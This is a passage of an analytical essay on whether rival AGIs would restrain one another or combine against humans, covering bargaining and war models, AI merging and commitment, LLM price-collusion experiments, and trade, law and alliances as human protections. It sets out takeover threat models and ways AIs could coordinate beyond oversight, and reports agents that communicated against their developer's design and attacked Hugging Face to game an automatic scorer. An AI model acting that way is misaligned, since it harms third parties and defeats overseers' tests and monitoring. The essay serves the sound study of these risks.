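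If Hubinger is right, a world in which a tenth of AIs advocate for humans is unrealistic. The AIs would be either all friendly or all hostile, and the number of systems would have little effect on the odds of either outcome. If the critic is right about fine-tuning, mixed populations are possible, and it might even be worth making systems different on purpose. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are wary of this because a more varied population could make it harder to align every AGI with the same strategy.

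### What if the systems go to war?

Humans might suffer badly if AIs fought each other, even with aligned systems on the human side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long and inconclusive wars between AGIs. Even AGIs that weren't targeting people might harm them by fighting over power stations, chip factories and communication networks, because people rely on the same electricity and networks for food and medicine.

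The authors acknowledge that if such wars are likely enough, people might do better to take the one-time gamble on a single ruler. The example of the ten systems gives a sense of how likely ruinous war would have to be. If one aligned system is enough and failures are independent, humans have a 65% chance of being protected without a war. War would have to ruin about 85% of those cases before a single ruler became the better bet. But if humans need two aligned systems, and failures share a cause half the time, the chance of protection is only 18%, and war would have to ruin only about 45% of those cases.

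Someone who cares about permanent disempowerment also has to compare the two outcomes over time, because a single ruler is chosen once, while rivals can go to war in any year. Suppose the annual chance of a war that ruins humanity is a constant 1%. Then the 65% chance of protection would fall below 10% in less than two centuries. The risk might well not be constant, since rivals could settle into a stable peace. A single aligned ruler could also change for the worse.

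War is usually wasteful, so two very capable systems could both benefit from agreeing to divide things roughly as they would expect a war to. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think AGIs would face two problems that, according to the political scientist James Fearon, can prevent such a deal. Each side may know more about its own strength than the other does, and have an incentive to bluff. The two sides may also be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. If the leading AGI can expect to do at least as well in a war later as it would now, a weaker rival gains little by making concessions to keep the peace, because they make a later attack more attractive.

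This fits awkwardly with their case for having many AGIs. They think multipolar outcomes become safer than unipolar ones as persistent conflict becomes less likely. But their model of when an attack succeeds assumes that AGIs can't avoid conflict by bargaining. In the model, a multipolar outcome can come about because an AGI attacked a target that had already prepared a defence, and they expect a long-term adversarial relationship to follow. That sounds like a world in which humans become casualties. They allow that an AGI might keep an agreement if it had a lot to gain from trade. They also suggest that a failed attack would hurt the attacker more if there were more AGIs, since more of them could punish it.

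Hubinger is less worried about conflict. He thinks most of the danger from failed bargaining would arise between misaligned systems and a coalition of humans and aligned systems, and he doesn't expect aligned and misaligned systems to coexist. His critic replies that humans are built very much alike and still fail to coordinate, and that even identical systems could come into conflict. If a shared flaw made every system misaligned but left them with different goals, humans would have no advocates among the systems and might still have to live through wars between them.

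Wu (2022), in a student dissertation titled *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, is more hopeful about conflict between AIs. One AI might stop another from exterminating humans because human extinction would benefit its rival more. An AI might also deal with its rivals before humans, which would give people time to secretly recover some strength. Wu quotes a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and a fisherman benefits. But unlike the fisherman, who is stronger than either animal, humans would probably be weaker than any of the AIs.

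### Better in every scenario?

Wu argues that humans are better off with many AIs than with one in the worst, best and intermediate cases. In the worst case, AIs enslave humans and later discard them, but rivalry among the AIs makes complete extermination less likely. In the best case, AIs want to help, and having several protects people against well-meant mistakes. For example, an AI asked to make people happy might decide to drug them. Nobody could stop it if it were the only AI in power, but other AIs could enforce rules agreed in advance. In the intermediate case, some AIs support humans and others don't, and people can join forces with the supporters. Wu accepts that this could end badly but thinks having a choice is better than having none.

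The argument depends on Wu's definition of competition, in which the AIs have different goals, none can destroy or control another, and the situation stays stable for a significant time. These assumptions rule out some of the main dangers of a multipolar world, such as one AI defeating the others after a destructive war.

Even if having many AIs is better for humans in every scenario, it can be worse overall, because the number of AIs can change how likely each scenario is. Suppose we score outcomes for humans out of 100. With one AI, the best case scores 90 and the worst case 0. With many, the best case scores 100, the intermediate case 60 and the worst case 10. If one AI gives an even chance of the best and worst cases, its expected score is 45. If many AIs give a 10% chance of the best case, 40% of the intermediate case and 50% of the worst, their expected score is 39. These numbers are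 made up, but the pattern is plausible, because it is harder for every one of many AIs to be benevolent than for a single AI to be, unless their alignment has a common cause.

Having many AIs might be dangerous even if each one did what its makers wanted. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers this situation and ends with the hope of a global moratorium on developing and spreading AGI. The first people to have a superhuman AGI would use it to enforce the moratorium, and would share the benefits widely to win over other governments. This plan would deliberately limit how many groups control such AIs, and it relies heavily on the first group to have one.

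Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's 10% might also change with the number of AIs. If developers expect the first powerful AI to take everything, each has a strong reason to hurry and cut back on safety work. If they expect several AIs to survive, a developer that comes second loses only some market share, so each can take more care. A multipolar future might therefore have a higher rate of alignment than a unipolar one, but it might also have a larger number of careless developers.

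Someone can therefore think that a multipolar outcome would be safer and still oppose creating more AGI projects. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that more projects would make a multipolar outcome more likely, but would also make it harder for humanity to decide never to build power-seeking AGIs, or to find and disable the dangerous ones in time. They conclude that adding projects may not make people safer on balance. They are more confident about measures that discourage attacks without adding developers, such as ensuring that an AGI faces worse consequences if its attack fails.

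## Would rival AIs check one another or combine against humans?

Some people hope that AI systems could protect humans by restraining each other, as the branches of a government usually protect citizens. According to the 2022 post *Cooperation with and between AGIs*, the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* predicts that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. The post replies that AGIs might keep such a system among themselves and still act towards humans like a government with no checks on it. A legislature and a court, for example, can restrain each other effectively while both ignore people who have no vote.

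Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects something like this. He imagines twenty systems, all much smarter than any human, that people have tried to set against one another. If all twenty can do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, he thinks they will find a way to cooperate, and that it is arrogant to expect otherwise. The designers may believe they have given each system a reason to inform on the rest, but the systems may see a strategy that the designers missed. Since none of them wants what humans want, their agreement need not benefit humans. Yudkowsky accepts that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include a traitor, but he doubts that the betrayal would help people.

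Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, writes in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that the hope for a balance of power is a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about military technology. But he thinks it fails if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, because what matters then is how the AIs' numbers and resources compare with those of humans. He also points out that people in a revolution can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to act together.

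This reply is conditional. Karnofsky asks his readers to suppose that AIs coordinate against humanity, because he wants to show how much trouble people would be in if they did. Whether they would coordinate is a separate question, and the case that they would has three premises:

- AI systems can make commitments that other AI systems have good reason to believe.
- Humans cannot take part in the agreement.
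- Each system does better by dividing the spoils than by fighting the others for all of them.

If AIs could not rely on one another's promises, each would expect the others to betray it. If humans could join a coalition of AIs, it might not be directed against them. If AIs gained more by fighting one another than by sharing, the coalition would never form or would break up early.

### Merging instead of bargaining

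AI systems may have ways of cooperating that humans lack. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) suggested one in *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list post from July of that year. He began with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities, because neither knows everything the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but find it harder to make managers and employees act in the owners' interest. Two AIs would face the same choice, but Dai thought merging might suit them much better. They could create a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals. If they built it correctly, it would have no private interests, unlike a manager.

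Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, where the AIs merge by combining their utility functions, the numerical scores they give to possible outcomes. He concludes that an AI that lets people switch it off or change it seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't, because the successor must either accept human control or refuse it. If merging is a large advantage, the systems that people can still correct will be at a disadvantage, and a developer might not notice this alignment tax when testing a system on its own.

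In its simplest form, the successor maximises a weighted sum of the two utility functions:

*U* = *w* × *U*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *U*<sub>2</sub>

Suppose one AI cares only about the number of paperclips and the other only about the number of pencils, and that a tonne of raw material yields equally many of either. If *w*, the successor's weight on paperclips, is exactly 0.5, the successor has no preference between the two, but at 0.51 it makes only paperclips. The AIs would therefore have a strong reason to fight over a very small change in the weights. They could avoid this by agreeing on fixed shares of the raw material instead, or the problem might not arise if each of them cared less about the millionth item than about the first.

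*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a deal of this kind. In one of its two endings, an American and a Chinese company each have a misaligned superintelligence, and by 2029 both countries have large stocks of advanced weapons. AI-assisted negotiations produce what people take for a peace agreement, but it is really a compromise between the two superintelligences. They replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to enforce the treaty but has inherited the distorted values of both. In 2030 the robot economy runs out of room and starts expanding into areas that humans control, and Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

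The authors wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, restarting many times until they found the result plausible. The scenario is a detailed story in which rival AIs combine, but it is little evidence that they would. *AI 2027 response* finds their combining implausible, because the American system is much more powerful than the Chinese one and negotiations between them would involve a lot of friction.

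The difference in power may be less of an obstacle than the critic suggests, because unequal rivals can agree on unequal shares. Fearon's two problems, private information and promises that neither side can trust, seem more serious. It is unclear whether superintelligent negotiators could solve them.

The same critic complains that the scenario has only two important AI developers. More developers would make a settlement harder, because two systems form only one pair, whereas twenty form 190, any of which might make a side deal. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) considers closer competition, with two American companies only a month behind the leader. It too has a Consensus-1. A reader who commented on this scenario describes a treaty that limits one AI to 25% of the resources of space and another to 50%, and leaves the rest to human institutions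 such as companies. So even writers who expect rival AIs to settle by treaty can imagine one that includes people.

Dai has also suggested that the number of rivals may fall without any treaty. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, he argues that copies of one AGI could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than any company does today, because they would have little to negotiate about. This could happen even if the AGI had no explicit utility function to merge, for example if every copy were loyal to the same person.

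### Would AIs believe each other's promises?

A merger still requires each AI to trust that the other will hand over its resources. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, thinks superintelligent rivals could establish that trust even if humans kept them from communicating. In *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying*, he argues that there are many ways to reason badly, but that reasoners become more alike as they improve. Each AI could therefore predict the others by examining its own thinking.

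Suppose people have separated the AI systems, and each has to decide whether to join a conspiracy that none of them has mentioned. Each knows that the others are weighing the same considerations in much the same way. If it decides to join and share the gains honestly, the others will probably do the same. If it decides to join and then cheat, it should expect them to cheat too, leaving all of them worse off. So each joins and shares the gains honestly. Ruthenis compares them to two criminals in separate interview rooms who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi. A third suspect, whom they know less well, tells a different story and appears to be lying.

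But two AIs can both reason well and still want different deals. They might agree that sharing is better than war, but disagree about whether the shares should be equal or in proportion to computing power, since each has a reason to favour the rule that gives it more. Good reasoning might not be enough to settle which rule to use, and if the AIs can't talk, they may guess differently.

Another proposal is that AIs could read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which the players submit computer programs that can read each other before choosing. If both players submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and betrays any other, both cooperate, and neither can gain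 by submitting a different one.

This result shows that selfish players who meet only once can cooperate, but only under demanding conditions. Their programs have to match exactly, so a single extra comma would make them betray each other. Each player must also be sure that the code it reads is the code its rival will run. An AI could show its rival a trustworthy copy of itself but run an untrustworthy one.

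Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that reading code will matter much for early cooperation between AIs. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says that these systems are likely to be messy, so they will have to understand each other by observing behaviour and using the same kinds of tools that humans would. On this view, early AI systems would have no special way to verify each other's promises. Christiano complains more generally that Yudkowsky takes considerations that are important in the long run and asserts, without argument, that they apply in the short run.

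Ruthenis is thinking about a later stage, when he expects superintelligences to have solved the alignment problem for themselves. Each could then state its own values exactly and check that a joint successor had the right ones. He suggests that cryptography might provide further guarantees, though he allows that a system might try to sabotage the successor in its own favour during construction. He and Christiano could both be right about their respective stages, in which case a balance between AIs might hold at first and then fail as the AIs became better at verifying each other's promises.

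*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the ways AIs could bind themselves and describes practical problems with them. The ability to make commitments does not always help a coalition, since an AI that can bind itself to keep a promise can probably also bind itself to carry out a threat. For example, two AIs will fight if each commits, before hearing from the other, to fight unless it gets 60% of the resources.

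### Why would the deal leave humans out?

If war is wasteful, that could also protect humans. A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* concludes that AIs would probably compromise with humans too, and adds that economic models routinely assume that people care about quite different things without predicting constant war between them. Someone who expects twenty AIs to share with each other because war is wasteful therefore has to explain why they would not share with humanity.

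One of several explanations Ruthenis offers is that humans could not verify the treaty. He imagines people playing AIs off against each other because they have not solved the alignment problem, so they can't check whether a system has the values it claims to have. Any of the AIs could teach them how to check, but each extra party to the agreement would leave less for the others. An AI under pressure could also give a false solution that people could not recognise as false.

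His main explanation is that powerful parties talk to each other more often, and with fewer misunderstandings, than they talk to weak ones. In his example, a tribe tries to play two colonising nations against each other, as the Haudenosaunee did, but the nations meet so often that the second learns of the tribe's offer to the first and makes the first a better one.

This seems to explain correctly how weak parties often lose, and it doesn't rely on any exotic theory of decision-making. However, it shows only that humans would be at a disadvantage in bargaining. The AIs would exclude humans entirely only if they could also easily take what they wanted from people. While people still control power stations, chip factories and the law, an AI that leaves them out of a deal gives up whatever they could have offered it.

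*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, a reply to Ruthenis, says he argues against a weak version of the case for many AIs. It says the better version, like Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's, relies on systems that are at least partly aligned. Such systems have an obvious basis for an alliance in their shared concern for humans. Misaligned systems with random long-term goals lack such a basis, though they might form their own alliance in response.

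Allies do not always have similar values. In the Second World War, the democracies allied with the Soviet Union against a common enemy, though they shared few values. Similarly, a misaligned AI that was losing to its rivals might side with humans for a time, and a partly aligned AI might abandon humans if it expected them to lose. The reply also depends on a mix of aligned and misaligned systems, which Hubinger doubts would exist.

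### Are AIs with different goals mortal enemies?

The pseudonymous blogger titotal thinks misaligned AIs would find it very hard to cooperate for long. Many arguments about AI risk suppose that such AIs would be single-minded maximisers. If so, titotal argues, a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser can't agree to differ, because each wants to fill the universe with its own product and only one of them can. The same is true of two paperclip maximisers if one wants metal clips and the other plastic. Even a routine software update could create an enemy, because if it changes a system's goals slightly, the old version has a reason to sabotage the new one before being replaced.

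In titotal's example, two AIs can each wait or attack the other. If both wait, they are sure to defeat humanity together, and each then has a 50% chance of defeating the other. If one attacks while the other waits, the attacker's chance of final victory is 51% and the victim's is 10%. If both attack, each has a 20% chance. Each AI therefore does better by attacking, whether its rival waits (51% against 50%) or attacks (20% against 10%), so both attack and both do worse than if they had waited. A third party could prevent this by punishing whichever attacked first, but the only one strong enough would be another AI, whose goal would be to destroy them both.

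The example depends on a difference of one percentage point. If a surprise attack left the attacker with a 49% chance instead of 51%, perhaps because the fighting alerted people to the danger, neither AI would want to attack a rival that was waiting. Each could then wait safely, as long as it expected the other to do the same. The example also gives the AIs no way to share. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should prefer a guaranteed half of the universe to a 20% chance of all of it.

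Two AIs are complete enemies only if every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Each would then be indifferent between a coin toss for the universe and the destruction of both, because its chance of winning the toss would be offset by its equal chance of losing. The paperclip and pencil maximisers would both much prefer the coin toss, so they aren't complete enemies. They also share an interest in preventing humans from switching both of them off.

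Any alliance between rival AIs might still end as soon as one could defeat the other, but that would do little to help people if the AIs had already disempowered them.

Titotal's argument about timing is more promising. An AI that waits becomes more capable, but developers keep creating new rivals. In titotal's model, an AI's chance of final victory is roughly its chance of defeating humanity divided by the effective number of competitors. Suppose its chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of competitors starts at one and triples every year. Its chance of final victory then falls from 1% to 0.67% after one year and 0.44% after two, so it should strike at once, even though it will almost certainly fail. If its chance of defeating humanity grows faster than the number of competitors, it should wait.

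Patient conspiracies are therefore less likely when takeover is hard and new AIs appear quickly. titotal thinks both conditions will probably hold, but admits that many AI safety researchers would disagree. titotal also expects AIs to bring down any rival that comes close to taking over, and perhaps to help people do so. The worst possibility titotal considers is a "mafia" of AIs that share what they know, destroy any system that refuses to join, and wait to act until they are sure of success.

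A conspiracy with many members is also vulnerable to informers. Suppose twenty AIs must all keep quiet, and each has an independent 5% chance of warning people. The chance that all stay quiet is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. If the twenty are copies that always decide the same way, the chance that all stay quiet is 95%. AIs that reason alike can more easily trust each other with secrets, and they are also more likely to share a flaw.

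### Can training keep AIs competing?

Christiano thinks people would use one AI to check another by training it for that task, whereas the arguments so far have treated AIs as agents that choose whether to compete. Developers train current systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that it scores better at some task. If the task is to find convincing objections to another AI's proposals, training will favour models that find them. Developers can keep searching until they find a model that does this well, and they do not have to offer that model a reward for informing on the other AI.

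Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's pessimism requires two separate claims to be true: that AIs will cooperate with each other, and that the activities people can check and train AIs to do will not work as checks and balances. He accuses Yudkowsky of switching between them. He adds that he may have misunderstood Yudkowsky, who may have been replying to weaker proposals.

Christiano's argument may have a gap. A model that learned to raise objections in training might stop when it has a real chance to take power, if it only learned to score well while people were checking. Whether training produces systems that keep competing is partly an empirical question. In the same essay, Christiano says there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and that this could look like an abrupt coup. The engineer Eric Drexler is more hopeful, and believes that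 people can avoid collusion among AI systems.

Markets provide some support for the hopeful view. Most people who work for a company care more about their own families than about its customers, but competition and law usually get useful work out of them. Competition and law might also make a company of misaligned AIs behave better than its members would on their own. This would work less well if every company rented its AIs from the same two or three developers. A baker who cheats customers risks losing them to the baker across the street, but not if both shops employ copies of one model that share a plan of their own.

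### What happens when language models play against each other?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI systems can go wrong. In miscoordination, agents with the same objectives fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different objectives fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete. The paper also discusses seven risk factors, including problems with making commitments. Making AI systems better at keeping agreements should help reduce conflict between them, but could also make it easier for them to collude.

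Price-fixing is the easiest form of collusion to study. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds, with instructions to pursue long-run profit. The agents could not message each other, and their instructions did not mention collusion, but they still settled on prices well above the competitive level. Prices varied with the wording of the instructions, and under one version the agents' profits came close to what a monopolist would have earned.

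This is a small example of rivals benefiting at the expense of an outsider, in this case the customer. The agents had opposed interests, since each could have won sales by undercutting the other. But collusion over prices is easy to sustain, because each side sees the other's price in every round and can punish a cut in the next. Collusion to seize power may be harder to sustain, because an AI that breaks its word may leave its partner with no later chance to punish it.

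Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether models learn to be generous. Groups of twelve agents each started with ten units of a resource. When one agent gave units to another, the recipient gained twice as much as the donor lost. Giving therefore increased the group's total, but each agent did better in the short run by keeping what it had. The more successful half of each group survived into the next generation, and the new agents could see the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative, while groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did not.

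The tendency to cooperate varied a lot between models from different developers, so it is not a general feature of language models, at least at that level of capability. But every group consisted of copies of a single model, so we cannot infer from the experiment whether a Claude agent would have been as generous to a group of Gemini agents.

Some evidence also suggests that models favour other models over people. Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked language models to choose between pairs of products, scientific papers and films, with one item in each pair described by a human and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item with the machine-written description, and did so more often than human judges did. This may reflect a preference for the style rather than loyalty to other AIs. Whatever its cause, a preference for machine-written text could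 disadvantage people who don't use AI if AI systems make most purchasing and hiring decisions.

All three experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Today's agents are far more capable and can work for much longer, so they may find agreements these models missed, or notice opportunities for betrayal.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents came to act together. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them on a test of hacking ability and meant each to work alone, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack.

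Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they seem to have wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the hardest 22%, which also fits a motive of passing the test.

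The agents were well organised, although nobody had set up the group. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a sprawling hierarchy in which one agent passed its work to a successor with a larger budget, which then assigned jobs to the others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to it. Some agents ran experiments that made them more likely to fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

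This is strong evidence that agents can combine on a large scale without being told to, even when their developer meant to keep them apart. It also counts against the idea that each agent will try to raise only its own score.

The incident is much weaker evidence about how rival AIs would behave. OpenAI says that an internal research prototype was the main cause, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the full report, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model he names. So copies of one model did nearly all of the work. The agents also had little reason to compete. A trick that fooled the scorer for one agent would work for hundreds of others, and no agent lost anything when another passed. They never had to divide a reward or trust a partner that would have gained by cheating them.

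Two models worked together, which suggests that cooperation doesn't require identical copies. But both came from OpenAI and had the same kind of task. A better test of Yudkowsky's prediction would use agents from competing developers, give them a prize they must divide, and offer each a reward for reporting the others.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the vast majority of the agents using the message board on the afternoon of 11 July were taking part by then. Many of the 500 of the 1,200 agents that did not take part may have been inactive at the time, so we can't conclude that 58% were willing to attack and 42% refused. We also don't know what most of the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board would have done.

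A few agents did show restraint. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* pointed to one that judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to deceive people, although it had played a leading part in the attack. But an agent that stays out checks the others only if it also warns someone or obstructs them.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Some readers thought this arrangement gave OpenAI too much control for the report to count as independent.

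The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it. One agent failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive, and a second agent, asked to review the same act, suggested that the first might have been too harsh. The investigators found no specific evidence that either agent had deliberately played down the deception. But even without colluding, a model can be a poor check on related models if it finds their justifications convincing. An overseer from another developer might do better, but Kim and colleagues found that different companies' models make correlated errors, which suggests that it would miss some of the same things.

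## Could humans keep a share of power through trade, law or alliances?

AIs that could combine against humans would still have to decide whether to fight people or make deals with them. Humans might keep some influence in the ways weaker parties sometimes have, by selling things to stronger parties, living under laws that the stronger parties also need, or siding with one of them against another.

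Trade could let humans keep some power even if one AI dominates, provided that AI gains more by paying people than by conquering them. Law and alliances depend on there being several AIs, because nobody can enforce a law against a single dominant AI, and it has no rival that humans could help. If several AIs need rules to protect themselves from each other, those rules could also protect people.

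### Why might an AI buy what it could take?

Countries sometimes take what another country produces by force, but they often trade for it instead. Bales thinks AIs might trade too. War harms even the winner, and an attacker may lose. People under attack might try to switch the AI off, with help from any AI systems they still controlled. An AI that wanted human labour, or only wanted people to leave it alone, might give up less by trading than by fighting. Both sides would also lose the benefits of trade if they fought.

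Bales mentions economic research suggesting that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, whereas their trade with many other countries can make it more likely, because each then depends less on any one partner. He tentatively infers that trade might promote peace most if there were just one advanced AI. But a lone AI could pay people just enough to keep them working, whereas several AIs that wanted human labour would bid against each other for it. Having more AIs might therefore get humans better terms but make peace less secure.

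Trade also requires humans to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people could remain worth hiring even after AIs could do every job better. They imagine a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists say that Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, because it couldn't find primes with the computing power it used to steer repair robots.

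Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that whether trade would protect people depends on what the AI is short of. People can live without advanced computer chips, so an AI short of chips could hire them in exchange for, say, new vaccines. But people need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to take the power supply and let them starve if it could maintain its servers with less energy than human workers would use.

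The tax example also assumes that Alice can't take Betty's house. Suppose a human worker saves an AI three units of computing power a day, but the AI could get five units a day from the land and energy that keep her alive. Hiring her is better for the AI than leaving her alone, but taking those resources is better still. Comparative advantage can show that an AI would gain more by trading with people than by ignoring them, but not that it would gain more by trading than by robbing them. That depends on how much they could resist.

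There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups had broadly similar abilities, so we can learn little from these results about what happens when one side's labour is no longer worth much to the other.

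### The Goldilocks zone

Bales uses the term "Goldilocks zone" for the middle range of capability, where AIs can control people but still need their labour or fear their resistance. If AI improves fairly continuously, some systems should pass through this zone. But the zone may not exist, because any system that could control people might already be too capable to need them. It may also be brief, and an AI might subdue humanity while passing through it and then lose interest.

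The zone is dangerous for humans, but they also have the most bargaining power there. An AI that needs or fears people has a reason to control them, but also a reason to pay or appease them. Bales leaves open whether the balance of capabilities there would favour trade or force.

An AI beyond the zone has little reason to dominate people, but also little reason to trade with them. Bales notes that humans who provide nothing of value to AIs lose one protection against harm. The AI may still want their land, energy and raw materials, so people remain at risk unless the AI's goals are modest or people can still retaliate when it takes these resources.

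Deterrence might help humans keep a share of power. Bales suggests that if humans had sufficiently destructive weapons that could survive a first attack, even a purely selfish AI might leave them the Earth and build its civilisation elsewhere in the galaxy. Salib and Goldstein propose a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people. Either threat could deter a single AI as well as it could deter several. But it would work only as long as the AIs couldn't disable it first or protect themselves from it, and a very capable AI would have a strong reason to try.

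With many AIs, some would probably still be in the zone after others had moved beyond it. This may not help people much. Bales points out that the most capable systems might decide what happens to humans, and that those in the zone might use the labour of other AIs instead of human labour. Even an AI that still needed human workers could trade with them but do little to protect them.

### Would AIs protect human property?

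Humans might be safer if AIs needed the same property laws. Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, have argued that AIs would have to protect their property from one another, so they would not want to weaken property rights by robbing humans. They add that AIs will also become obsolete. If a model helps to rob people because their labour is no longer worth much, a newer model may later rob it for the same reason. Similarly, modern societies could confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, but younger people would then wonder whether they were next. If property remained secure, people could live on investments and pensions even if nobody wanted to hire them.

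Others in the same discussion replied that AIs able to take over together could write rules that exclude humans. They could divide human property among themselves and still enforce their contracts with each other. Until they were strong enough to do this, they might obey the law only because they would be caught breaking it.

History provides some support for each side. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign lenders couldn't recover the money they had lent these merchants, and because they couldn't be sure who would be next, they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants.

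The Cherokee Nation is a less encouraging example. In 1832 Georgia gave away Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery. The US Supreme Court ruled the same year that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but in 1838 American soldiers began forcing most of the remaining Cherokees to move west. The settlers don't seem to have concluded that their own farms were in danger. They relied on the law to protect the land they had taken, and everyone knew that it didn't protect the Cherokees.

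Humans would be easy to tell from AIs, so a rule that protected only AIs could be stable. People would be safer if their finances were entangled with those of AIs. An AI that had lent money to humans, or owned shares in the same companies, would lose money if other AIs robbed those humans, as the foreign lenders did in Portugal. But if the property were worth much more than the debts, the robbers could afford to compensate the lenders. Obsolescence may give AIs a stronger motive to protect human property, since an old AI would have little reason to feel safe among AIs that took property from anyone who had stopped being useful.

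Even secure property would not give people a say in how civilisation develops. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies and immigrants often have enforceable contracts but no vote, and that few governments tax them until their property is worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of having them there. They are discussing whether AIs could live this way under human governments. Humans might one day live this way under AIs, with houses and pensions but no vote. In Bales's terms, those humans would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

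### Humans as members of a coalition

In a multipolar world, humans could side with some AIs against others, which Bales thinks would make it riskier for any AI to use force against humans. Their influence would depend on whether their help could change who won. Suppose one AI has 46% of the world's military and economic strength, another has 44%, and humans have 10%. If more than half is enough to win, each AI would win with human help but not without it, so humans could ask for a lot in return. But if the stronger AI grew to 51%, it would win even if humans sided with its rival.

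A small state can belong to a coalition and have no influence over its decisions. In the early years of the European Economic Community, when its Council voted by majority on a Commission proposal, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. Luxembourg was still safe and prosperous because its neighbours had other reasons to treat it well.

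Humans would have similar problems if AIs could get the same help from another AI, or if humans' share of the world's resources became too small to matter. Humans might start with useful things to offer, such as control of power stations or of governments that other people obey, but these would be most valuable early on, while AIs still depended on them.

Humans would probably do best to keep the weaker AI from losing, without helping either AI win. If their ally defeated its last serious rival, it would no longer need them, and they could not make it keep its promises. This happened to the Haudenosaunee after they helped Britain drive France from the continent. A balancing policy works only while at least two strong AIs remain rivals, which humans may not be able to ensure.

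### When is peace better than war?

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies political science's bargaining model of war. Two sides can either agree on how to divide a pot of resources or fight over it. War destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. If one side has a chance *p* of winning, it can expect to gain *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and the other side can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to only 1 − *d*, so some division of the full pot always gives both sides more than they expect from war.

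For example, suppose the resources in dispute are worth 100 a year, humans and AIs are equally likely to win a war, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each side expects 40 a year from war, so both should prefer any deal that gives humans between 40 and 60 to war.

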